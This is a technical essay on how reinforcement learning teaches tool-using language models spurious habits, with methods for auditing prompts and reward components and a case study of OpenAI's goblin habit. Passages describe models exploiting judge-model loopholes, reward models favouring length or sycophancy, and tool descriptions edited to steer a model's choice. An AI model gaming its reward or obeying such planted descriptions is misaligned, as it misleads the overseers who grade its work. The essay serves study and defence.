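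A KL penalty seldom restrains the agent much. For a starting model that searches half the time, the coefficient would have to be about 0.43, roughly ten times the value in *DeepSeekMath*, to keep the search rate from rising above 80%.

The hint experiment by Soubki and colleagues fits this account. Models whose hints were right half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint, whereas frequency matching would predict about half. The result from Yang and colleagues fits less well. Their cue had a clear effect when 80% of the prompts containing it were paired with search, but the effect disappeared at 70%, which is still a majority. They trained for only 30 steps, and their questions showed which tool was useful, so the assumption that the model could not tell the cases apart did not hold. The calculation shows which way training pushes the model, but a real run may never reach the end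 point.

### What a label specifies and what a reward credits

An image classifier learns from labels that give the correct output for each photograph. A reward for a right answer doesn't show which actions a tool-using model should have taken, so GRPO credits a needless search along with the rest of the rollout.

The contrast is weaker for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to reproduce example responses token by token. Every token acts as a label, so the model learns to copy a needless search in an example just as it does the reasoning. Researchers often create the examples by sampling a model and keeping the responses with right answers. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 responses per question and discarded the wrong ones. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled up to 128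 and kept one right response. Like the reward, this filter depends only on the outcome, so it lets through the same needless calls. Reinforcement learning also makes the wrong rollouts less probable and draws the next batch from the updated policy, so errors in assigning credit can compound.

A model can also learn a misleading regularity from correctly labelled examples. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned only on counterexamples to false mathematical statements. It then asserted that 70% of true theorems were false, whereas the base model had mostly declined to commit to an answer. Reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned checkpoint, with a reward only for the outcome, removed the bias from fine-tuning and raised performance on true theorems above the base model's.

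### Which method generalises better

That result agrees with a common view of the two methods, whose slogan is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). They trained a model on a card game in which it had to combine four cards into a formula equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning with the same amount of computation lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task that switched from compass directions to left and right, accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning.

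When Chu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a checkpoint that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning, it could not restore performance under the new rule. In the failures they examined, the model kept applying the old rule. A policy that has almost stopped sampling alternatives would behave this way.

Later studies traced much of the gap to the training data. Lin and colleagues used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After supervised fine-tuning on bare answers, their Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles with the usual commands (up, down, left and right) and none when the prompt renamed them. They then tested a fake version where the prompt gave new names but the scoring still accepted only the old ones. The model solved 93% of those puzzles, so it still had the ability but was ignoring the instructions.

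The instructions had never varied in training, so the model did not need to use them. When the researchers used random command names in training, success under unseen names rose to between 84% and 92%, and success in the fake version fell to zero. With worked reasoning added to the examples, the model reached at least 97% under new names, compared with 55% to 76% for reinforcement learning. Success in the fake version directly measures a shortcut, although here the model ignored a relevant feature rather than relying on an irrelevant one.

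The amount of training also affects how well a model generalises. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, it had improved little on some tests outside mathematics and scored worse on others. After eight passes, its score on a coding test had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%, though the training also weakened its resistance to harmful requests. Hou and colleagues noticed that reinforcement learning usually uses eight rollouts per question, while supervised fine-tuning uses one example. When they gave both methods the same number of rollouts, including wrong ones, supervised fine-tuning generalised about as well as reinforcement learning, and it generalised better when trained on a mixture of two data sources.

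Apart from the fake version of the puzzles, these comparisons measured accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. A model can do well on such tasks and still respond to an irrelevant tag, especially if the tag changes only its tool calls. Fewer studies have measured reliance on cues. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted features such as an irrelevant date in 10% or 90% of the training examples. They compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from collected judgements of good and bad responses. Those two methods did better on mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on most questions about a document. Neither of the two trains on fresh rollouts from the model, so the result is only weak evidence about GRPO.

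*Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning strengthened the instruction's direct effect on the answer, an effect the paper treats as spurious. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, reduced that effect but also weakened the link between the written reasoning and the answer.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) measured how much a misleading cue, such as a user's remark "I think the answer is B", raised the probability of the wrong option at successive training stages in two families of open models. The effect grew in 12 of 13 tests between the DPO checkpoint and the final reinforcement learning checkpoint. Supervised fine-tuning also contributed, since about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a cue, were enough to make a base model follow cues in chat format. Because the reinforcement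 learning comparison starts from the DPO checkpoint, it doesn't show whether more supervised fine-tuning would have had the same effect.

Li and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the data matter more than the method. They trained models both with informative suggested ratings and with suggested ratings shuffled at random across images. Before training, changing the suggested rating from low to high moved the model's score for the same image by 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Reinforcement learning increased this shift to 1.37 points when the suggestions were informative and reduced it to 0.007 when they were shuffled. The same algorithm therefore strengthened or nearly removed the model's reliance on the suggestion, depending on whether the suggestion predicted reward.

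Li and colleagues did not run supervised fine-tuning on the same cues. None of these studies used the same planted cue to train one model both by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning on its own rollouts. It is therefore an open question whether reinforcement learning makes an agent more dependent on cues than supervised fine-tuning would, and "RL generalises" is a poor reason not to check.

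### What the classifier remedies require

Sagawa and colleagues judged a classifier by its worst-group risk, the highest average loss in any group:

$$R_{\max} = \max_{g} R_g$$

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a remedy for spurious correlations, minimises the worst-group risk instead. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still uses worst-group accuracy as its main measure.

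*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) points out that group DRO requires a group label for each training example. Related methods look for rules that hold equally well in several environments, such as different hospitals, and require data already divided into those environments. Researchers who plant a tag know the groups, but a developer with a real collection of prompts may not know which feature is the cue.

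Knowing the groups would not be enough, because in Yang and colleagues' main experiments the groups that would break the link were empty, so there were no examples to upweight. The risk also has to measure the right error. A method that measured error only in the final answers to the tagged arithmetic problems would find almost nothing to correct.

Reweighting methods can work without group labels. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a classifier briefly, finds the examples it gets wrong and trains again with more weight on them. In the bird example, those mistakes would include many waterbirds on land. But this method would not give more weight to an arithmetic problem that the agent answers correctly after a needless search, because the problem is a success by the only available label.

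Last-layer retraining is meant for a network that already represents both the bird and the background but whose final layer gives the background too much weight. Researchers keep the rest of the network fixed and refit the final layer on a small set of images in which bird and background are unrelated. In a language model, the final layer sets the probabilities of all tokens at every step, so refitting it would alter far more than the decision to search.

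The cue effect may also arise earlier in the network. Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between two checkpoints. These patterns determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved each checkpoint's cue effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. Reducing attention to the cue lowered its influence, but in one model it removed about as much of the benefit of correct suggestions as of the harm from wrong ones.

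A developer could instead train a small classifier on the model's internal activity to decide whether to allow a search. That would again require prompts in which the cue and the need for a tool are unrelated, each labeled with the correct tool choice. These labels are harder to keep accurate than labels for birds, because the correct choice can change during training. The model may need a calculator for a problem at the first update but have learned to do the sum by the hundredth. The developer would have to test the current model with and without the tool and update the labels as it improves.

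## Checking the training prompts for cues that predict a tool

A developer can look for misleading cues before training starts, because the prompts contain both the cues and the tasks they accompany. But prompt sets contain many regularities, and it is hard to know which ones matter. Yang and colleagues planted cues in a training set one at a time. Their results are the best guide so far to how strongly a cue must correlate with a tool before an agent learns to act on it, and to which tools are at risk.

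### The definition and the cue effect

Yang and colleagues split a prompt into the task $q$ and a cue $c$ that has no bearing on which tool the task needs. Their formal definition of a "tool spurious correlation" for a tool $T$ has two conditions:

$$\pi(T \mid q, c) \gg \pi(T \mid q)$$

$$P(R=1 \mid q, T) \le P(R=1 \mid q, \text{not } T)$$

The cue must make the policy much more likely to pick the tool, and picking the tool must give no better chance of reward than picking something else.

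To estimate the first condition, they give the trained model each test question twice, once with the cue and once without. The cue effect is the tool-call rate with the cue minus the rate without it, in percentage points.

The cue effect doesn't test the second condition. Yang and colleagues rely on their choice of tasks to meet it, since a web search should not help with school arithmetic. A developer whose tasks are less clear-cut would have to measure whether the tool helps. The sign $\gg$ also sets no minimum, so a cue effect needs a baseline. Some tags might lead the model to call a tool before any training because of what they mean. The researchers therefore also measured the cue effect in the untrained model and in a model that had the same training without any cue.

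### Six cues and two kinds of question

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters. The training set had 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and 500 difficult math problems from DeepMath. In each run, the researchers added one cue to every question from one source and left the questions from the other unchanged.

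Three of the cues suggested searching: the web-index tag, a tag reading REFERENCE, and an instruction at the end of the prompt to put the final answer between answer tags and write nothing after it. The other three suggested code: a notebook cell header, the opening line of a Python script, and a tag reading CODE.

Each run had 30 GRPO updates of 64 prompts each, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. The model went through the data about twice and produced about 15,000 rollouts. Each condition had one run, with one random seed. The test questions came from the two training sources and from two collections the model had not trained on, GSM8K (arithmetic) and 2Wiki (factual questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles).

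When the search cues accompanied the factual questions in training, the model searched far more on mathematics with the same cue:

| Cue on factual training questions | DeepMath searches, with / without cue | Cue effect | GSM8K searches, with / without cue | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 22.6% / 2.7% | +19.9 | 40.1% / 0.9% | +39.2 |
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | +21.7 | 9.5% / 0.0% | +9.5 |
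| REFERENCE tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | +7.7 | 21.3% / 1.2% | +20.1 |

The same cues changed the search rate by less than half a point in the untrained model and by less than two points in the model trained without cues, so nearly all of the effect came from training on cued questions. The size of the effect depended on the test questions as well as the cue. The answer-format instruction had slightly more effect than the web-index tag on difficult mathematics but only a quarter as much on school arithmetic, so a developer who tested on only one set of questions could rank the cues wrongly.

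The code cues, which were attached to the mathematics problems, had no comparable effect on factual questions. On Natural Questions, the cue effect for Python calls was −0.3 points for the notebook header, +0.7 for the CODE tag and +5.2 for the script line. Most of the +5.2 effect appeared even without training on the cues, since the script line raised Python use by 3.4 points in the untrained model and by 4.1 in the model trained without cues.

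Accuracy was an unreliable sign of needless searching. On GSM8K it barely changed with the web-index tag but fell by nearly 12 points with the answer-format instruction, a drop too large for the needless searches to explain. On DeepMath, the answer-format instruction lowered the cue-trained model's accuracy by 8.6 points, but it also lowered accuracy by 5.2 points for the model trained without cues and 3.6 for the untrained model, and neither of those searched much. Much of the loss on these hard problems probably came from the instruction itself. A developer who notices such a drop should read the transcripts before attributing it to the searches.

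### Why the code cues did nothing

Yang and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because the agent associates a cue with a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well. During training, the model's accuracy on validation questions from Natural Questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while its accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%.

The search and code cues also differed in meaning, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the cues swapped. When code cues accompanied the factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, the effect on searching was at most 3.5 points. When search cues accompanied the mathematics problems, they changed Python use in factual questions by only −1.2 to +2.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that competence makes a shortcut possible and that the shortcut is much stronger when the cue's meaning fits the tool.

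The evidence on meaning is mixed. The answer-format instruction had the largest effect on DeepMath, yet it does not mention searching. Yang and colleagues count it as a search cue because search-based systems often use that format, but mathematics training uses it too. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) includes a GRPO prompt for GSM8K in which the answer must go between the same kind of tags, with no search tool involved. The instruction also differed from the other search cues in length and position. It came at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to write.

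A cue that suggests code may also make the model less likely to search at first. The model trained without cues searched on 2.4% of plain DeepMath problems but only 0.2% of those with the notebook header. The model trained with the header on factual questions searched on 5.3% of DeepMath problems with the header. That is an increase of about five points from 0.2%, more than the reported cue effect of 3.5 suggests. A mismatch between a cue's meaning and the tool may therefore slow the growth of a link between them without preventing it, and the training run was short, at 30 updates.

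The competence claim rests on two tasks, one that the model learned and one that it didn't. The same results would appear if Python calls gave no advantage. GRPO would then not make Python more likely on cued prompts, so no link could form, and flat accuracy on DeepMath would be expected. On factual questions, a search supplies facts that the model lacks, so rollouts with a search tend to earn higher rewards, and accuracy rises as searching spreads. The advantage from searching would then create the link, and competence would be a by-product of that advantage.

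*VerlTool* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the training software that Yang and colleagues used, and its experiments support this alternative. In one run, a model learned to write database queries and could execute them to check the results. It reached 83.9% on a standard test, compared with 73.4% for its starting model without tools. But after several dozen updates it made far fewer calls, because it could increasingly predict what a query would return. In a web research task, where the model could not memorise the results, calls rose sharply. So tool use tracked how much the tool helped, even as skill at the task increased. This evidence is indirect, because neither run had a planted cue.

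Mathematics accuracy can rise with this model. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (2025) also mixed search questions with DeepMath problems, and used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the planner in a system with search and Python tools. Reinforcement learning raised the system's average on three mathematics tests from 31.7% to 51.5%. Both explanations predict that the agent in such a run would learn to associate a code cue with the tool. They differ for a task that the agent already solves reliably with the tool but would solve just as reliably without it. The agent would learn to associate a cue on such a task with the tool according to the competence explanation, but not according to the advantage account. Yang and colleagues did not test that case.

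### How strong the link has to be

In the runs described so far, the cue predicted the useful tool perfectly. Yang and colleagues then weakened this link for the answer-format instruction by varying how often search was the useful tool for training questions with that cue. At 50%, the cue did not predict which tool was useful.

| Cued questions paired with search | Cue effect on DeepMath | Cue effect on GSM8K |
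|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect falls away between 80% and 70%, which the researchers describe as a threshold. This is plausibly because the question's content predicted the right tool in every condition. As the cue became less reliable, content became the better predictor, and training may have tied searching to content instead. If so, the threshold should depend on how easily the model can recognise the need for a tool. Factual questions and mathematics problems are easy to tell apart, but a weaker cue might be enough to produce the effect in a set where only some factual questions need a search.

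The exact position of the drop is uncertain because each row comes from only one run. The same untrained model scored 58.2% on plain DeepMath problems in one set of results and 55.0% in another, which gives some idea of the noise. A cue effect of 20 or 40 points is far larger than that difference, so the existence of the shortcut is well supported. The ranking of the cues, the 80% threshold and the role of competence are much less certain because they come from one small model, artificial tags and a single seed.

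The paper also says that reinforcement learning can amplify spurious correlations in the training data. Its experiments compare reinforcement learning on prompts with and without a cue, but do not include supervised fine-tuning. They show that training on cued prompts created the link between the cue and the tool, but not whether supervised fine-tuning would have created a weaker one.

### Cues in ordinary training sets

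The format of a prompt can predict its source even if nobody deliberately adds a tag. *SynLogic* (2025) and *SRPO* (2025), two projects that trained models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, each used one prompt template for mathematics and another for code. In such a mixture, the template always identifies the type of task. If the agent also had a Python tool that was useful for only one type of task, the template would predict the tool as perfectly as the web-index tag did.

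Prompts from different datasets can still differ when they share a template. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, mostly in lower case, whereas DeepMath problems contain mathematical notation. These differences were present even in the run that Yang and colleagues describe as having no cue.

*ResT* (2025) uses a training mixture built for tool use, with 4,000 examples from three collections. One collection, with 2,000 examples, was about deciding whether to call a tool or answer directly. Another, with 1,000, consisted of tasks that require one or more calls, so any quirk of layout peculiar to it would predict that a call is needed. In the remaining 1,000, random strings replaced the names of tools and their arguments so that the model had to read the descriptions. This removes one cue, but a random-looking name also indicates which collection the example came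 from.

These could give rise to a spurious correlation, but none of the three papers tested whether a model learned one. There is better evidence that ordinary wording can control tool calls. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, changed a single verb in programming requests to Qwen3-8B. Asking the model to "write" a function often led to a tool call, while asking it to "discuss" the same function led to a text reply. They kept 500 pairs of prompts in which changing the verb flipped the decision, so the pairs show that a verb can determine whether the model calls a tool, but not how often this happens.

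The fixed part of the prompt also affected whether the model called a tool. Gong and colleagues separated it into role instructions, descriptions of the tools and a template showing the format of a tool call. The model almost never called a tool without the template. When the template was used alone, the probability of a call was close to 1 whatever verb the request contained. The tool descriptions made the model sensitive to the wording of the request.

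They also found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated the two kinds of prompt. Adding it to the "discuss" prompts made the model call the tool. After adjusting its size, they could use the same direction to trigger web searches, database queries and emails. So tasks with little in common share part of the process that decides whether to call a tool, which may help explain how a cue from factual questions could affect arithmetic. The direction controls whether the model calls a tool, but doesn't by itself explain why it picks a search over Python.

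A verb is also harder to judge than a tag, because it can change what the user is asking for. "Discuss this function" may be a request for text, in which case a model that stops calling tools is responding correctly. The verb is a spurious cue only when changing it doesn't affect whether the tool is needed.

### Names, descriptions and order of the tools

The prompt usually also lists the available tools, and models can pick up cues from that list. In *Hammer* (2024), Lin, Wen and colleagues studied models that had learned to call functions by supervised fine-tuning. They replaced function and parameter names with random strings but left the descriptions intact, so the prompt still contained everything needed to choose a function. The performance of one model, xLAM-1B-fc, dropped sharply. The researchers then trained their own models on examples with random names, and the performance of these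 models fell much less when the names changed.

Other tests confirm that tool names affect performance. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function names with "func" and a number, and performance fell slightly on one dataset and severely on two others. *EO-Gym* (2026), an environment for agents that analyse satellite data, includes a milder test that replaces the first word of each tool name with a synonym, such as "derive" for "compute". *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) adds decoy tools to the list, each designed to expose a particular mistake, such as choosing a tool whose name looks right but whose function is wrong.

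Descriptions can have an even stronger influence. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two copies of the same tool and added a sentence to one copy's description, calling it the most effective function for the purpose and telling the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used the edited copy correctly more than seven times as often as the original. Order alone also skewed the choice. When the two descriptions were identical, Qwen2.5-7B used the first tool correctly in 76.7% of cases and never used the second correctly.

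In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for what predicts a model's preference among interchangeable tools, using ten groups of five. The best predictor was the similarity between the user's request and the tool's description, although their linear models left more than 60% of the variation unexplained. They also trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text full of information about one tool. That tool's share of calls within its group rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, and ended at 12.8%. This training used no reward, so exposure to a tool in the training text can by itself change how often a model picks it.

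More recent models are still sensitive to the tool list. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with tools that differed in one respect at a time. The names and arrangement of a tool's input fields had the largest and most consistent effect. For example, when the address field in one of two email tools was named "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models chose that tool 1% to 10% of the time. When the field was named "receiver", they chose it 35% to 51% of the time. The models probably took "recipient_id" to mean an account number, in which case avoiding the tool was sensible.

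The names of the tools had little effect in that study. This may not contradict the earlier results, because Li, Qiao and Gao compared one meaningful name with another, whereas *Hammer* and *Live API-Bench* removed the meaning altogether. When two tools differed only in their names, their position in the list often determined which one a model chose. In a test with two tools for placing an order, all five models picked the first on the list at least 92% of the time. A difference in function could override this preference. When the request asked for a copy to go to a second person and only one email tool had a field for it, every model chose that tool, even when it was listed second.

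None of these studies trained a model by reinforcement learning on final answers, so they don't show that such training causes the preferences. Most of them also concern tools that do the same job, so favouring one doesn't mean making a needless call. They are relevant here because the tool list can differ between training sources. If the prompts for factual questions list search first and those for mathematics problems list Python first, the order becomes a cue to the source, and models are already sensitive to order. The list can't predict the source if it is the same, in the same order, in every prompt.

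### Auditing a prompt set

An audit should use the prompts exactly as the model receives them, including the system prompt, tool list, tags and format instructions. Many cues come from the template, so someone who reads only the original questions would miss them.

The developer then makes a table with one row per prompt. Its columns record the prompt's source, the tool that is useful for it, and whatever surface features a script can extract: tags, templates, opening verbs, notation, capitalisation, length, and the names and order of the tools. The source is only a rough guide to the useful tool, since a model may know some facts without searching and may need Python for only some calculations. Running the starting model on a sample of prompts with and without each tool gives a more accurate label. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful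 checklist of reasons a task may need a tool: the computation is too large, the model lacks the knowledge, or it cannot carry out the steps reliably.

For each feature, the developer compares how often the tool is useful with the feature and without it. The comparison matters because a feature that goes with search 90% of the time reveals nothing if 90% of all the prompts need a search. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, 500 of which need a search, the result might look like this:

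| Feature | Prompts with it | Search useful, with feature | Search useful, without | Removable without changing the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-format instruction | 500 | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Mathematical notation | 440 | 0% | 89% | Usually |
| Opens with "who", "when" or "where" | 260 | 98% | 33% | No |
| Blank line before the question | 300 | 70% | 41% | Yes |

The last column separates cues from content. A question that opens with "who" often does need a fact, so an agent that responds to that opening is behaving correctly. The format instruction and the notation are more suspicious, because the developer could change either without changing the task. Mathematical notation also shows that a feature can predict that a tool is not useful, which could teach an agent not to search when it should.

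The sweep by Yang and colleagues is a reason to start with removable features whose link is 80% or stronger. It doesn't establish that 70% is safe, because it tested one cue with one run per setting. The number of counterexamples also matters, because if no prompt combines the format instruction with a mathematics problem, nothing in training can contradict the link.

Rare features can seem to predict the source purely by chance. In a set divided equally between two sources, a word that appears in five prompts has about a 6% chance of appearing in only one source's prompts. Ten thousand such words would produce about 600 perfect but meaningless correlations. Requiring each feature to appear in at least 20 prompts nearly eliminates these. To find features that nobody thought to list, the developer can delete the question from every prompt and train a simple classifier to guess the source from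 the remaining text. If the classifier does better than chance, the template contains cues to the source.

If many features are flagged, the developer should decide which to check first. Under both the competence and advantage accounts, the priority is tools that are starting to improve results. During the first updates, the developer should therefore record how fast accuracy is rising on each source and how much better rollouts with a given tool do there than rollouts without it. Cues linked to a tool with a large and growing lead should be checked first. This order may change as training continues. For example, if Python calls began to raise mathematics accuracy after 200 updates, the code tags that had no effect in the first 30 would need another check.

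## Checking whether the reward favours a habit by accident

Even when the prompts contain no misleading cues, the scoring can favour a habit by accident. Besides giving a point for a right answer, developers often add other scores, such as a judge model's rating of the writing or a bonus for using a tool. Any of these may be higher for outputs with a feature that nobody meant to reward.

The best-documented case from a deployed system is the habit OpenAI's models had of mentioning goblins and other creatures. The habit also appeared in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but it affected the agent's wording, and OpenAI did not link it to the choice of tools. A developer can still use OpenAI's method on a tool habit by looking through the rollouts for search calls instead of mentions of creatures.

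### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs of the goblin habit to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to add those words to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

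The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI had a clue to the cause. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of them, Nerdy, told the model to be playful and acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explained part of the difference, but mentions had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training the model to adopt personalities was amplifying them.

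The company used Codex to compare outputs produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it favoured the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

If the reward had no bias, about half the datasets should be positive. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them positive. A fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few datasets.

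OpenAI applied this reward only to prompts with the Nerdy personality, yet mentions without it rose during training by nearly the same proportion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rate rose from 1% to 5% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.02% to 0.1% without it. Both rates rose fivefold, which for rare words means nearly equal increases in log-odds, as expected if training made the word more likely everywhere. By contrast, the searches that Yang and colleagues studied stayed rare without the tag. A developer who measures only the difference between prompts with and without a cue could therefore miss a habit that has spread to both.

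### Auditing each part of the reward

To repeat this audit for a tool, a developer needs saved rollouts and the score that each component of the reward gave them. For each task and component, the developer subtracts the average score of the rollouts without the habit from the average score of those with it, skipping tasks where all or none of the rollouts have the habit. The developer then averages each component's differences within each dataset. The rollouts are compared within the same task because an easy task might both earn high scores and lead to needless searches.

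Suppose the reward is 1 point for a right answer plus a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how thorough the response looks. An agent attempts one arithmetic problem eight times and runs a needless search in four of the attempts.

| Rollouts | Right answers | Judge's ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the search | 3 of 4 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Without it | 3 of 4 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.65 |

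The correctness score is neutral, and the judge favours the search by 0.15. One problem proves little, so the developer repeats the comparison over many problems in four datasets:

| Dataset | Correctness, with minus without search | Judge's rating, with minus without search |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Unit conversion | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Factual questions | +0.22 | +0.14 |
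| Code explanation | 0.00 | −0.02 |

In three of the four datasets, the judge gives higher scores to rollouts that include a search. This may be justified on factual questions, where searching also produces more right answers. On arithmetic and unit conversion, searching doesn't produce more right answers, so the judge needs fixing there.

In the group of eight above, where a correct answer earns a full point, a preference of 0.15 separates the average advantages of rollouts with and without the search by only about a third. If all eight answers had been right, only the ratings would differ, and their standard deviation is just under 0.1. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so the average advantage would be about +0.77 with the search and −0.77 without. With a reward for correctness alone, the same group would have had no effect. A small side score therefore gains influence as such groups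 become more common.

Length can distort such an audit. A rollout with a search is usually longer, so a judge that scores long responses higher will appear to reward searching. Reward models, the networks that developers train on human preferences to score outputs, have long had this bias and still do. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists response length and sycophancy among the spurious correlations that these models often exploit.

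Format can have the same effect. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gives the example of a reward model that learned to favour bullet points regardless of their content. To correct this, it pairs two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels them a tie, so that format adds no reward when the content is irrelevant. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to explain a reward model's preferences, checks the explanations by altering responses, and uses the biases it finds to build corrective training data. For a tool audit, a simpler precaution is to compare rollouts of similar length and layout.

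### Editing a rollout and scoring it again

Even a careful comparison does not show what the reward responds to. Outputs with goblins may have scored higher because they were wittier throughout, or because the scorer favoured the creature itself. OpenAI describes the fault as unknowingly giving high rewards to metaphors with creatures, but the comparison it published fits both explanations. Rescoring the same outputs with only "goblin" replaced by an ordinary noun would help to distinguish them.

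In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on the rewards of search agents before any training. One of their edits deleted every search and search result from a rollout but kept the final answer and its citations. When the reward depended only on the outcome, the deletion never lowered the score, so the reward gave no credit for searching. When they added a penalty for tool use, the deletion raised the score. This is desirable if the search was needless, but here it also gave a higher score to an answer whose citations the agent had never looked up.

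The full reward combined answer quality and support from sources with small penalties for suspicious behaviour. On all 593 questions, it correctly scored the rollout lower when its searches were deleted. Deleting them avoided the penalty for tool use but triggered two of seven warning flags, which together lowered the score by about 0.16 points.

In a subtler edit, Liu and colleagues replaced a citation with one to a real passage that the agent had never retrieved. In the worst case, about 6.7% of the edited rollouts scored at least as high as the originals. A heavier penalty for citing unretrieved passages reduced this to zero, but the figure rose to 3.4% when they added several more penalties. Some original rollouts had already been losing points for a different citation fault, and the swap removed that fault, which partly offset the new penalty.

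That result matters for the most obvious repair. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the task reward in proportion to the unwanted habit:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,a) = r_{\text{task}}(x,a) - \lambda\, s(x,a)$$

Here $s$ is the habit's score for a prompt and rollout, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The formula is sound as long as $s$ measures the right thing and the other terms don't change. *HERALD* is a reason to rerun the edits after every change to the reward, even one that only adds a penalty.

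An edit test shows what the scoring rewards, which can differ from what the model will learn. In the training runs for *HERALD*, only 18 of 58,368 rollouts contained the fault that the heavier penalty was meant to discourage, and the agent did not commit it less often afterwards. The covariance equation predicts this, because training can hardly select against a habit that almost never occurs.

A habit that a reward favours can spread only if the model produces it often enough during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, with scores from judge models that it could exploit using known output patterns. The model initially produced these patterns too rarely for any of them to spread. The researchers therefore planted them in earlier fine-tuning examples, and a pattern then took over in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems.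 A developer with a long list of accidental preferences in a reward should start with those that favour habits already present in the rollouts.

A reward audit can also find nothing even when training has gone badly wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that should have been writing multi-line code edits but collapsed within 30 steps to outputs of about four tokens. Almost no attempt at the task succeeded, so most groups consisted entirely of zeros, which left hardly any score differences for an audit to examine. The fix in such a case is easier tasks or a less sparse reward.

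### What the goblin evidence leaves unproved

OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from Nerdy training. It did not report repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, which would test this directly. The habit rose almost equally with and without the prompt, which could reflect transfer from one condition to the other or something else that affected both, such as another reward component or a change in the data. OpenAI reports the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creatures but not how strongly it favoured them, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the rise this preference could explain.

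The audit also does not explain why the model first started mentioning goblins. A reward can only reinforce a word that the model already produces, and OpenAI notes that the pattern may have begun before GPT-5.1. The habit was concentrated where the Nerdy reward applied, and that reward gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins. The Nerdy reward is therefore still the most plausible amplifier, though it is unknown how much of the rise it caused.

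### How reused outputs carry a habit forward

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5, which launched without the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

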